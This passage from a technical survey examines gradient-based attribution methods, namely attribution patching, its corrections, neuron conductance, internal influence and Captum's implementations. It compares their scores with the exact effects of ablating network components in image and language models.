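Integrated Gradients was developed to address saturation, and its method also works here. We can shrink unit 1's weight gradually from 1 to 0, with everything else fixed, and average the gradient along the way rather than taking it only at the intact weights. The gradient is 0 while $w_1$ is above 0.5, because the sum $w_1 + 1$ exceeds the cap, and it is 1 when $w_1$ is below 0.5. The average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the original weight of 1 gives exactly the leave-one-out score of 0.5.

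This works for any single component, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. The path here runs from the ablated component to the intact one, so the total change along it is the leave-one-out score by definition:

$$F(\theta_i) - F(0) = \theta_i \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla F(s\,\theta_i)\, ds$$

The output can have kinks but must be continuous. Two points are enough for unit 1, since the gradients at weights of 0.25 and 0.75 are 1 and 0, which give the right average. A network with many kinks may need more points.

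Averaging the gradient along the path requires a separate path for each component, so ten points per component on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 would take 23,060 forward passes and as many backward passes. Leave-one-out gives the same scores exactly with 2,307 forward passes. The averaging is therefore pointless as a shortcut, but it shows that the gradient score's error comes from using the slope at one end of the path instead of the average slope.

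Shrinking all components together along one shared path would take less computation, but unit 2 would then shrink along with unit 1, and the sum would drop below the cap earlier. Unit 1's average gradient would be 0.75 instead of its leave-one-out score of 0.5.

### Ancestry in pruning

Researchers first used these estimates for pruning, which shrinks a network by removing the parts that matter least. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky attached a multiplier to each unit, equal to 1 in the intact network and 0 if the unit is absent. They then took the derivative of the error with respect to the multiplier at 1. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation.

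LeCun, Denker and Solla published Optimal Brain Damage soon afterwards, a method that removed individual weights. It assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and the estimate relies on the second-order term. To keep the calculation manageable, the method used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives each weight $\theta_k$ the importance $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{kk}\theta_k^2$. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, traces most later second-order methods to this work and its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon.

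The argument for dropping the first-order term does not carry over to component attribution. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss over the training set may be close to zero, but the gradient of the margin on one photograph need not be, because gradients for different photographs can point in opposite directions and cancel only in the average.

Molchanov and colleagues returned to the first-order term in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They scored each feature map by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss. In their implementation, computing the scores for Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long, though they add that a better implementation might be only 50% slower. The pruning survey reports that first-order methods are usually much faster but lose slightly more accuracy.

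The absolute value makes sense for pruning, which depends on how much removing a part changes the loss. It is unsuitable for component attribution because the linear estimate must show whether a component raises or lowers the output. Some pruning scores also take the absolute value of each weight's product before summing. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* describes one such score as common practice. For the two-weight filter above, the products are 3.4 and −2.4, so this would give 5.8, whereas the first-order effect of removing the whole filter is 1.0.

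*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) later compared first-order scores with the measured effect of removing parts of image networks and found significant agreement. The scores worked best when computed after batch normalisation. This is expected from the calculation with the stored mean of −2, where the score before normalisation estimates the effect of inserting a large constant and the score after it estimates the effect of removing a signal.

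### How well the estimate matches single ablations in language models

Most recent measurements compare attribution patching with exact activation patching in language models. They use activations and contrasting prompts instead of zeroed weights, but the approximation is the same, so the errors they find may also occur with gradient-times-parameter.

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another, and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes as evidence that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. The slope is weak evidence for this, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with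 that correlation and equal spread would give a fitted slope of 0.52 anyway. The paper's analysis of individual outliers is more convincing. As the activation moved towards its replacement, the output rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the total change.

The size of the components seems to matter a lot. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 prompt pairs from the Mary-and-John task. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods was 0.006. A few extreme values can ruin a correlation of this kind, so the estimates for some layers may still have been useful. In GPT-2 small, the estimate for the first MLP layer failed conspicuously.

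Kramár and colleagues tested how quickly attribution patching can find the components with the largest effects. They ranked the components of Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) by estimated effect, then patched them one at a time from the top. Attribution patching found the important components with fewer forward passes than any of the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups. Overestimating components did little harm because patching them corrected the estimate, but wrongly estimating a component's effect as near zero was a bigger problem because that component might never reach the top of the list.

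*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Zhang and Wang (2026), measured the error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest exact effects for each model and task. The average error, as a percentage of the range of all exact effects, ran from 7% to 69% across fourteen model-task combinations. It was mostly below 25% on the Mary-and-John task and above 40% on recall of facts. Attribution patching can also rank components far from their correct positions. One GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

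The method can also fail for an entire model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089 and not statistically significant. For one type of change, directional perturbations, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

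### Attention and cancellation

Two kinds of failure account for many of the missed components in Kramár and colleagues' experiments. One is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from all positions, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends, as its score rises.

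Suppose a key's score puts it at 6 on this curve, where its weight is 0.998, and patching the key moves it to −1, where its weight is 0.269. The weight falls by 0.729. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the straight line predicts a fall of 7 × 0.0025, or about 0.017, which is about 40 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of computation. In Pythia-12B, the change recovered most of the missed attention components on a prompt about cities and countries.

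The other failure is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it indirectly through later layers. If the true direct effect is +1.00 and the true indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025. To detect such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect reveals the positive one. Their improved method, AtP\*, combines this change with the attention fix.

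A complete AtP\* score averages absolute values, which discards the sign, so it cannot be used as a coefficient in the linear estimate. Using only the attention fix keeps the sign. Blocking the gradient also helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that gradients can also vanish for influential attention scores because softmax redistributes the weight. If two positions carry the same information and the head attends less to one, it attends more to the other, and the output barely changes. The paper's method, GIM, modifies the gradients of softmax and normalisation to account for this. When Zhang and Wang tested GIM against the exact effects of single components, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution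 patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two findings are largely compatible because patching a single attention score causes the same redistribution. The score's exact effect is therefore small, and a method that undoes the redistribution will overestimate it. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find whole circuits (sets of connected components that perform a task) rather than estimate single effects.

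### Averaged gradients and relevance rules

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses Integrated Gradients to score edges. Its method, EAP-IG, runs the network on a series of inputs between the altered prompt and the original one and averages the gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the method as interpolating between the word embeddings of the two prompts. All components share this interpolation path, so $m$ steps take about $m$ times as long as plain attribution patching, however many components there are.

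Sharing one path across components reduces the compute EAP-IG needs, but it loses the exactness of averaging along each component's own ablation path. As the input moves, all components change together, as units 1 and 2 did when they both shrank. The averaged gradient is less likely to be zero by accident, but it need not converge to the effect of ablating a single component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes both versions and gives near-zero gradients as the reason for averaging.

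Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, instead changes the backward pass by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for passing credit for an output back through the layers. In a transformer, most of its propagation rules amount to treating part of a nonlinear function as a constant.

Layer normalisation shows why this can help. The function subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all of the activations by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient times the activations, summed over the list, is therefore zero, even though replacing the whole list with zeros would wipe out the signal. The relevance rule treats the standard deviation as a fixed number, which makes the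 function linear and allows the score to be nonzero. Nanda had already blamed layer normalisation, together with large activations, for the failure of attribution patching on the residual stream.

With these rules, the correlation for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956, and the computation still took two forward passes and one backward pass. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture. In a separate test on circuits for subject–verb agreement, RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

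### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to the estimate. They do not need the full Hessian, because a second backward pass can compute its product with the displacement directly. If the displacement is large, they split it into several steps and apply the correction at each. The following results are from their comparison, with the error on the top five components in per cent:

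| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Gradient averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
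| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task. The displacement was so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path, so the correction overshot. Using more steps fixed this.

The 64% error on facts in the last column is puzzling. That column averages the gradient over ten points along each head's own patching path, so it should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows, for the reason given above for single components. Either the output changes very abruptly along these paths, or the estimates and the exact effects refer to slightly different interventions. For Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, averaging with four times the compute still left an error of 18.8%, which favours the second explanation. If that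 explanation is right, part of the remaining error in the table does not come from the straight-line approximation.

Zhang and Wang also tested correcting the estimate with only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which would take less compute. This made the estimate much worse, with errors above 750%. The curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Most of the error in these models therefore arises in later layers.

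One proposed warning sign of a poor approximation is the size of the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded half the true effect, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. In a ReLU network, this ratio would usually be zero, so it would be useless as a warning.

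Like averaging along a component's own path, the correction takes more computation for a single head than the ablation it is supposed to replace. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step and ten for five steps, on top of the forward passes. Ablating the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer.

### Learning the error from a few exact ablations

A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses the computation for exact patching instead. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, therefore measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates of the unmeasured components. It uses the remaining computation to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

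With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP had an average error on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B that was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that spent the same running time only on checking the largest estimates. The error was 11% to 24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are about 1% of a layer. The corrected scores keep their sign, so they could serve as coefficients in the linear estimate, but the experiments tested only single effects.

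The estimates need much more correction on some tasks than on others. In Gemma-2-9B, bringing the total error below 1% of the total effect by exact checks alone requires measuring 32 neurons per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the Mary-and-John task and 5,664 for factual recall.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, instead of from a sample across the whole range, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. A similar problem affected a version that learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average score on new ones. That version reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual recall in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% for one of them on the Mary-and-John task. The earlier measurements had favoured prompts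 on which a head's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably unrepresentative of the head's average error.

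## Computing neuron conductance and internal influence

Gradient-times-parameter uses a single gradient, computed on the intact network with its actual input. Neuron conductance and internal influence use gradients at a series of inputs between the reference input and the actual one, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. If the reference is a black image, the series is the actual image at increasing brightness. At each step, both methods take the gradient of the output with respect to every hidden unit's activation. Conductance multiplies this gradient by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step and adds up the products. Internal influence averages the gradients without multiplying them by the change in activation.

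### Conductance from the chain rule

Dhamdhere and colleagues obtain conductance by dividing Integrated Gradients among the units of a hidden layer. Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the activations of these units. If the input can affect the output only through this layer, the chain rule splits the gradient for feature $i$ into one term per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

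In each term, the second factor is the feature's effect on the unit and the first is the unit's effect on the output. Replacing the full gradient in the Integrated Gradients formula with the term for unit $j$ gives the conductance of that unit for feature $i$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are evaluated at the intermediate input $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, so they vary with $\alpha$. Summing the conductances over all features gives the unit's total conductance, $\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)$.

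Conductance for a single feature helps explain what a unit responds to. In a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters with high conductance for the words "not good" in the sentence "this is not good". They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network to see which produced high conductance in the same filters. Many of these sentences contained negation or qualified praise, with a few errors. Total conductance measures how much the unit matters, and Shah and colleagues use this version as a baseline.

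In the small network, the input has one feature and moves a distance of 1. The gradient of the output with respect to unit 1 is 1 until the input reaches 0.75, where the sum of units 1 and 2 reaches the cap, and 0 afterwards. Unit 1's activation rises at a rate of 1 throughout, so its conductance is 0.75. Unit 2 has the same conductance. For unit 3, the gradient is always 0.1 and the activation changes at a rate of −5, so its conductance is −0.5. The three conductances add up to 1.0, the full rise in the output. Unit 1's conductance is halfway between its two true effects, 0.5 when unit 2 is intact and 1.0 when unit 2 is ablated.

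A unit has zero conductance if the output never responds to it, or if its own activation never changes along the path from the reference input to the actual input. In the second case, conductance can fail to predict the effect of ablating the unit, because it measures only the effect of changes along that path. For example, if a unit's activation is 2.5 on the black image, the actual image and every image in between, its conductance is zero, but setting the activation to zero could change the output considerably.

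If the rest of the network is linear, a unit's conductance is exactly how much the output would fall if one reset the unit to its activation on the reference input $x'$. For example, if the output is $a\,y_1 + b\,y_2$, the conductance of the first unit is $a\,(y_1(x) - y_1(x'))$. This equals the effect of zeroing the unit's activation only if that activation is already zero on the reference input.

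### Completeness, and how a residual connection breaks it

The conductances of a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. To prove this, sum the conductances over all units and swap the order of the sums:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the full gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, so the right side is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores for all features, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$.

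The proof requires every path from input to output to cross the layer. Residual connections violate this condition. They carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output, and both ResNets and transformers use them throughout. The output then depends on $x$ in two ways, through the units and through the bypass, so the gradient has an extra term:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} + D_i$$

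$D_i$ is the gradient through the bypass. The conductances include only the first part, so their sum omits the part of $F(x) - F(x')$ that comes through the bypass.

For example, suppose a layer has one unit, $y = 0.5x$, and a residual connection adds the input back, so that $F = x + y$. With an input of 1 and a reference input of 0, the output rises from 0 to 1.5. The unit's conductance is 0.5, and the residual connection accounts for the remaining 1.0. Scoring the residual connection as another unit, or scoring the sum $x + y$ instead of $y$, restores completeness.

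The image network that Dhamdhere and colleagues used did not have this problem. It uses the GoogLeNet architecture, in which the hidden layers they scored join the outputs of several parallel branches, and the following layers take only the joined output as input. In the ResNets and the Vision Transformer of Shah and colleagues, residual connections bypass nearly all components.

Even in a network without residual connections, completeness holds only for one layer at a time. In a plain chain of ten layers, the scores in each layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the scores of all units add up to ten times that amount. A linear estimate built from components in every layer would therefore badly overstate the output's change from the reference input. Shah and colleagues measure the correlation between estimates and true outputs, which does not penalise this overstatement because correlation is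 unaffected by any factor common to all the scores.

### The path through the hidden layer

Conductance is awkward to compute because its formula contains the derivative of every unit with respect to every input feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to TensorFlow. This approach scaled poorly, so they limited their comparison with single ablations to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these derivatives are unnecessary. Write the intermediate input as $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each feature moves at a constant speed, so $x_i - x'_i = dx_i/d\alpha$. Substitute this into the total conductance, move the sum over features inside the integral, and take out the factor that does not depend on $i$:

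$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\Big)\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule again, the bracket is the speed at which the unit's activation changes as $\alpha$ grows:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The formula no longer contains the input features. It is now Path Integrated Gradients, which generalises Integrated Gradients to paths that need not be straight, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. As the picture brightens, the layer's activations move from their values on the reference input to their values on the actual input. Their path is usually curved because the preceding layers are nonlinear.

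It also follows that conductance is the same before and after a fixed function that acts on each unit separately, such as ReLU or batch normalisation in evaluation mode. If $v = r(y)$, then a small change in $y$ multiplied by the gradient with respect to $y$ equals the resulting change in $v$ multiplied by the gradient with respect to $v$. By contrast, gradient-times-parameter and its activation version could give a filter's output opposite signs before and after batch normalisation.

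A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ steps. The method of Shrikumar and colleagues works as follows:

1. Form the inputs $x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, n$.
2. Run the network on each input and store the activations $y_j^{(k)}$.
3. For $k = 1, \dots, n$, backpropagate from the output function and store the gradients $g_j^{(k)} = \partial F/\partial y_j$.
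4. Multiply each gradient by the change in activation during the step that led to it, and add up the products:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_j^{(k)}\,\big(y_j^{(k)} - y_j^{(k-1)}\big)$$

With five steps, the small network runs on inputs of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Unit 1's gradients at the last five inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its activation grows by 0.2 in each step, so the sum is 0.6, compared with an exact score of 0.75. Fifty steps give 0.74. Unit 3 gets its exact score of −0.5 with any number of steps because its gradient is constant.

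One backward pass covers all layers, so fifty steps score every component in the network with about as much computation as 150 forward passes. Leave-one-out takes 22,721 forward passes on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

### The definition of internal influence

Leino and colleagues define internal influence more generally, with three choices for the user to make. The slice is a place to cut the network in two. The first part, $h$, turns the input into hidden activations $z = h(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns these activations into the output. The quantity of interest is the output function. The distribution of interest, $P$, specifies the inputs over which to average. The influence of unit $j$ is then its average gradient:

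$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx$$

If $P$ contains only one image, the influence is the ordinary gradient at that image. If it contains the images of one class, the influence shows which units matter for the class in general. A third option is to spread $P$ evenly over the line from a reference input to the actual input, which gives

$$\chi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\, d\alpha.$$

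This is the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues compare with conductance, and it differs from the path formula for conductance only in lacking the factor $dy_j/d\alpha$. In the small network, the missing factor makes no difference to units 1 and 2, because their activations rise at a rate of 1. It does affect unit 3:

| Unit | Change in activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
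| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Unit 3 has a positive influence because raising its activation would raise the output. But its activation is negative, so the unit lowers the output, and its influence has the wrong sign for component attribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smaller network, in which a single unit computes $y = -x$ and the output is $y$. At $x = 1$, the output and the conductance are both −1, but the influence is +1 for every input and path.

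Influence also depends on the scale of the activations. If we divide unit 3's incoming weight by ten and multiply its outgoing weight by ten, the network still gives the same output for every input. Ablating the unit has the same effect, and its conductance is still −0.5, but its influence rises from 0.1 to 1.0, above that of units 1 and 2. Similarly, a filter's influence differs before and after batch normalisation by the factor that the normalisation multiplies its output by.

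### The axioms, and the dispute over completeness

Leino and colleagues justify the average gradient with axioms. Three of them concern inputs:

- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- **Distributional marginality.** If two functions have the same slope with respect to an input everywhere in the distribution of interest, the input has the same influence on both.
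- **Distribution linearity.** The influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the influences over each of them.

Only the average gradient satisfies all three. Suppose the distribution contains a single input $a$, and compare $f$ with a linear function that has the same slope as $f$ at $a$. By marginality the two functions have the same influence, and by linear agreement that influence is the slope. Every other distribution is a mixture of single inputs, so by distribution linearity the influence is an average of slopes.

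Two further axioms extend the result to hidden units. Slice invariance requires a unit's influence to be the same wherever one cuts the network, provided that the unit computes the same function and the output depends on it in the same way. The preprocessing axiom requires a hidden unit that perfectly reproduces a missing input from the remaining ones to have the influence that this input would have had. The proof cuts the network so that the first part passes on the whole input together with unit $j$'s activation. The earlier result then applies because the unit acts as an additional input.

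Leino and colleagues use the marginality axiom to make the measure ignore a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its data, because that behaviour is unpredictable. Averaging along a line from a black image works against this aim, since most of the line consists of darkened pictures that the network may never have seen in training. This version of influence, which resembles Integrated Gradients, still satisfies the axiom formally because one can choose any distribution, but it loses much of the axiom's benefit.

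Unit 3 has a coefficient of 0.1 in the output, so linear agreement already implies its positive score. Whether this score is a mistake depends on what one wants to measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a sign that disagrees with the output highly undesirable. Leino and colleagues reply that this objection presupposes completeness, which they see no reason to require of a measure of sensitivity. They distinguish attribution, how much of the output belongs to a unit, from influence, how sensitive the output is to the unit. They also point to power indices, which measure the voting power of committee members. One well-known index satisfies completeness and another does not, and which one is appropriate depends on how independently the members vote.

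This reply is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but it does not help with the linear estimate, which adds up scores to predict an output and so needs scores in the output's units. Influence is the change in output per unit of activation, so adding it up across neurons makes sense only if their activations change by similar amounts.

### Class detectors in VGG16

Leino and colleagues designed internal influence to find units that matter across a whole class, and they tested it on that task. They used the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet.

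In one experiment, they set these units to zero in order of influence and recorded how fast the score for the predicted class fell. The score fell at nearly the same rate whether they ranked the units by influence on the individual image or by average influence over the class. Rankings of pixels by Integrated Gradients worked much less well when averaged over a class. This makes sense because a pelican can appear anywhere in a photograph, but the units that respond to its features are likely to be the same.

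They then used the class rankings to build detectors, which they call experts. For a given class, they kept some of the units with the largest positive influence and some with the most negative influence, and multiplied all other activations in the layer by zero. The detector's answer is "yes" if the reduced network still predicts the class and "no" if it predicts any other. They tried many combinations of how many units to keep of each kind, and chose the one with the best recall, the share of the class's images that the detector recognises. They gave units ranked by average activation a similar test. The results for five random classes were:

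| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best detectors kept less than a quarter of the units. As few as 1% of the units, about 41, were enough to match the full network's recall. Detectors based on activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and recognised nothing with only about 1%.

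Precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) was 1.0 in every case. This is surprising for a network with 1,000 classes, and may mean that the test included few images from other classes. If so, some of the improvement in recall could come from zeroing the other units, which may bias the network towards predicting "pelican". The comparison between influence and activation is more reliable, because both kinds of detector removed units from the same layer and could benefit from the same bias.

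Each detector comes from a large joint ablation that sets more than three quarters of a layer to zero. But the experiment used influence only to rank the units, whereas Shah and colleagues require the scores to predict the output when added up. The layer also favours influence if the slice comes after the ReLU. Activations there cannot be negative, so a positive slope always means that zeroing the unit would lower the output, to first order.

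Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the two measures at finding units for a class, and conductance did better. They took four groups of five ImageNet classes, two with related classes (dogs and water vessels) and two random ones. For each class, they added up every filter's scores over about 30 images. They selected the filters with the highest totals, trained a simple linear classifier on them and tested it on about 20 further images per class. Averaged over the four groups, the accuracy was:

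| Filters selected | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient times activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| 15 | 55.8% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 60.5% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

Guessing would give 20%. The test sets were small, but the gap between conductance and influence is more than 14 points in every row. The comparison is not quite fair to Leino and colleagues because it averages gradients along lines from a reference input, whereas the VGG16 detectors used gradients at real images of the class. In the same paper, conductance also agreed better than influence with single ablations.

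### Reference input and number of steps

The choice of reference input affects both scores. If we move the reference input of the small network from 0 to 0.5, the cap is inactive for only half of the line. Units 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.5 and an activation change of 0.5, so each has a conductance of 0.25. Unit 3 keeps its influence of 0.1, but its conductance shrinks to 0.1 × (−2.5) = −0.25. The conductances now add up to 0.25, which is the output of 1.0 minus the new reference output of 0.75.

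Conductance thus accounts for the difference between the outputs on an input and on its baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues assume that the output is near zero on an uninformative input, which is plausible for the probability of one class among a thousand. The correct-class margin can be far from zero on a black image, because the network still scores some classes higher than others. If the margin is 1.5 on the cat photograph and −3.0 on the black image, the conductances of a layer that all paths cross add up to 4.5. A linear estimate for that layer needs a constant of −3.0 to match the intact network's output. Setting the constant to zero, as Shah and colleagues do, shifts all estimates for an example equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation.

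The number of steps matters most when the gradient changes abruptly along the line. Completeness provides a check for conductance because the scores should sum to a known total, which is 1.0 in the small network. Five steps give 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, while fifty steps give 0.98. The check can miss errors that cancel between units. Internal influence has no such check because its scores have no known total.

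Shrikumar and colleagues computed conductance with 10 and 100 steps on a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they ablated groups of units, the average prediction error differed by less than 0.2% between the two settings, so ten steps were probably enough for this network, though a deeper one may need more. Going from 10 to 100 steps only increased the running time from 564 to 1,083 seconds, because their program processed all steps for an image in one batch. Multiplying the gradient at the actual input by each unit's difference from its reference activation took 14 seconds.

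### From units to filters

Both measures score single activations, and a convolution filter produces one activation per position in the image. A first layer with 12 filters and a 32 × 32 output has 12,288 activations, or 1,024 per filter. To score a component such as a filter, one has to combine the scores of its activations into a single number.

Dhamdhere and colleagues score a filter by adding up the conductances at all its positions. This suits conductance, since each term is a share of the same total and the filters' scores still satisfy completeness wherever the units' scores do. A sum of influences is less useful because it measures how fast the output would change if the filter's activation rose by the same amount at every position, which rarely happens with real images. The size of the sum also depends on the number of positions, which is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 feature map and 16 for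 a 4 × 4 one, so filters in different layers are hard to compare. Averaging over positions instead would change how filters rank across layers, but not within a layer.

### What the Captum library computes

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source library of attribution methods for the neural network framework PyTorch. Shah and colleagues used this library for both adapted baselines. The library's `LayerConductance` class follows the method of Shrikumar and colleagues with small changes. Captum multiplies each change in activation by the gradient at the start of the step instead of the end. In the five-step example, this gives unit 1 a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the difference shrinks as the number of steps grows.

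The default is 50 steps, with points spaced by the Gauss–Legendre rule. This rule normally achieves high accuracy by giving each point its own weight. `LayerConductance` uses the points but not the weights, so it computes an ordinary step-by-step sum with uneven steps and gains no special accuracy from the rule. With the default settings, the points also stop short of each end of the line by about 0.05% of its length. Neither detail should matter much for smooth gradients.

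The default reference input is a tensor of zeros. Most image networks take images normalised by subtracting the average colour of the training images, so zeros represent a uniform greyish image. Anyone who wants a black reference image has to supply its normalised version.

According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, `LayerConductance` can also return a convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$, which can serve as a rough check on the approximation. For a layer inside a residual branch, the delta also includes the part of the output change that passes through the skip connection. It can therefore stay large no matter how many integration steps one uses, so a large delta there does not show that the scores are inaccurate.

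The class handles one layer per call. Scoring the 49 convolution layers of the ImageNet ResNet-50 separately takes the equivalent of about 7,500 forward passes per image, a third of the number for leave-one-out. Storing the activations and gradients of all layers together would reduce this to about 150. The library returns a score for every activation, which the user then sums over positions.

`InternalInfluence` uses the same default reference input and number of steps. Captum computes the layer's gradient at each intermediate input, multiplies it by that point's weight and sums the results. The calculation doesn't use activations, so the score is the average gradient that Leino and colleagues define, for a uniform distribution along the line.

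Shah and colleagues cite the definition of internal influence by Leino and colleagues, but their description does not match this calculation. They describe internal influence as applying Integrated Gradients directly to a layer's activations, as though the layer were the input. This would be a different score, which Captum calls `LayerIntegratedGradients`. It draws a straight line between the layer's activations on the reference input and those on the actual input, feeds points on this line into the rest of the network, and multiplies each unit's average gradient by its total change in activation.

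In the small network, this third score equals conductance, because the activations are proportional to the input and already move in a straight line. The three scores separate if the path is curved. Suppose a layer has two units, $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$, the output is $y_1 y_2$, and the input moves from 0 to 1:

| Captum class | Score of $y_1$ | Score of $y_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
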